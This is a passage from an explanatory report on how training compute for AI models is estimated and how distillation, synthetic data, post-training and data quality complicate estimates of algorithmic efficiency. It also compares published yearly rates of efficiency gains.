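Distillation also affects one of the main results from the 809 models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. The last model in that series is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP covers only about 100 billion training tokens, so the figure leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

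Synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, causes the same problem. For example, the training compute total for Microsoft's Phi models leaves out the compute used to write their synthetic text and to train the models that wrote it.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student took 5.9 × 10²³. Adding all of the teacher's compute multiplies the student's total by 18. If the teacher's compute is split equally among ten students, the factor is only 2.7. Neither rule is clearly right, especially if the developer also sells access to the teacher.

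To avoid the distortion, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models when measuring progress in training efficiency. This works only if the developer discloses the distillation.

### Training after the first phase

Developers first train a model to predict text, a phase called pretraining, and then train it further with other methods. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Writing an attempt takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes additional compute. Applying the formula only to the pretraining text leaves out both.

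A chart that counts only pretraining can omit a large amount of compute. According to an entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later phase of training with a smaller model. Such a chart would make GPT-5 look even more efficient than it was. Developers publish so little about the later phase that Epoch AI could not reliably estimate the trend in compute used for it.

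Reinforcement learning also makes training tokens hard to define. The total could include every attempt the model generated, only the attempts it learned from, or none of them. A model that generated a trillion tokens during training and learned from a tenth of them could be plotted at three different positions on the chart.

### Text of different quality

Counting training tokens gives all text equal weight. Suppose one developer trains a model on 12 trillion different tokens, and another trains a model of the same size on 3 trillion tokens four times. Both models process 12 trillion tokens and need the same compute, but the second sees only a quarter as much distinct text. An analyst who counts processed tokens would put both models at the same point on the axis, which hides the repetition, so separating them requires counting distinct tokens.

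Developers also remove duplicates, filter out poor text and pay for new material. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Expert-written examples can be expensive but add few tokens and little computation. A model trained on them looks efficient on both axes even if its training cost a lot.

In an Epoch AI article, Anson Ho thinks better data probably explains much of the apparent progress in algorithms. But he considers the evidence incomplete, because some studies found fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

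### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Where developers do not report training compute, Epoch AI estimates it for its database of notable models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods.

The preferred method is to calculate operations with the formula at the start of this section, using active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model and including every pass through the data. This is possible only if the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text.

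Another method starts from the hardware:

> training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed, so either model in the first table would need between 330,000 and 550,000 hours on an H100. Uncertainty about utilization alone therefore changes an estimate by less than a factor of two.

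If almost nothing is known about a model's training, Epoch AI can estimate its compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are useless for judging efficiency, because a model with a high score gets a high compute estimate. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any analysis of compute and benchmark scores.

Each database entry has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval:

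| Label | Likely error | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | up to a factor of 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | up to a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | up to a factor of 31 | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 is in the speculative category because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The database records fine-tuning separately and does not adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

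Published training compute figures for closed models can differ widely. Du gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷, ten times as much. They take their figures for large closed models from a website's estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain. GPT-4.5 looked relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model in their analysis, and overestimating its compute would make it look less efficient. When they excluded all of the website's estimates, compute remained the main driver of the highest scores.

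### How fast the required compute is falling

As developers improve their methods and data, reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. Recent estimates of the yearly improvement range from a factor of 1.6 (Gundlach, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*) to a factor of about 60 (MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*).

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor |
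|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Competitions to train a small language model quickly, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, from 809 models | about 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on a scale that combines 38 benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho's article for Epoch AI (February 2026) | Personal best guess for all phases of training | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |
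| MIRI | Lowest training compute at each level of the Artificial Analysis index | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) |

The figure of 3.5 comes from the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found between periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. The figure excludes advantages specific to one company or model, which MIRI's method includes.

Two releases close together can produce extreme annual rates in MIRI's approach, as they can with prices. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would reduce the required compute by a factor of more than 200 million. The difference between MIRI's median and its weighted average also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of weights.

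The estimate by Ho and colleagues also depends heavily on which models they use to measure the effect of compute. They first estimate how much capability rises with compute within families of Llama models, then attribute the remaining improvement among leading models over time to better methods and data. A smaller estimated effect of compute therefore leaves more improvement to attribute to methods and data. The resulting estimate is a factor of 4 a year based on the Llama 2 family and 20 based on Llama 3.1.

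Efficiency gains may not follow a single yearly factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. One is the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, which today's language models use. The other is the better balance between model size and training data that came from the Chinchilla research.

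Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 10²³ FLOP, the gains average a factor of about 2.2 a year, but that figure is extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP.

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight is on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of inference efficiency, which they derived from the prices of open models, so the result does not measure training progress alone. The other half comes from studies of training compute, one of which covers image recognition.

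The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also compares training and inference figures. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months. The price-based estimate implies that better algorithms alone, without cheaper hardware, halve the cost of inference about every seven and a half months. The similarity is weak evidence that either figure is right, because training compute and inference cost can move in opposite directions. For example, training a smaller model for longer to reach the same capability increases training compute but reduces inference compute.
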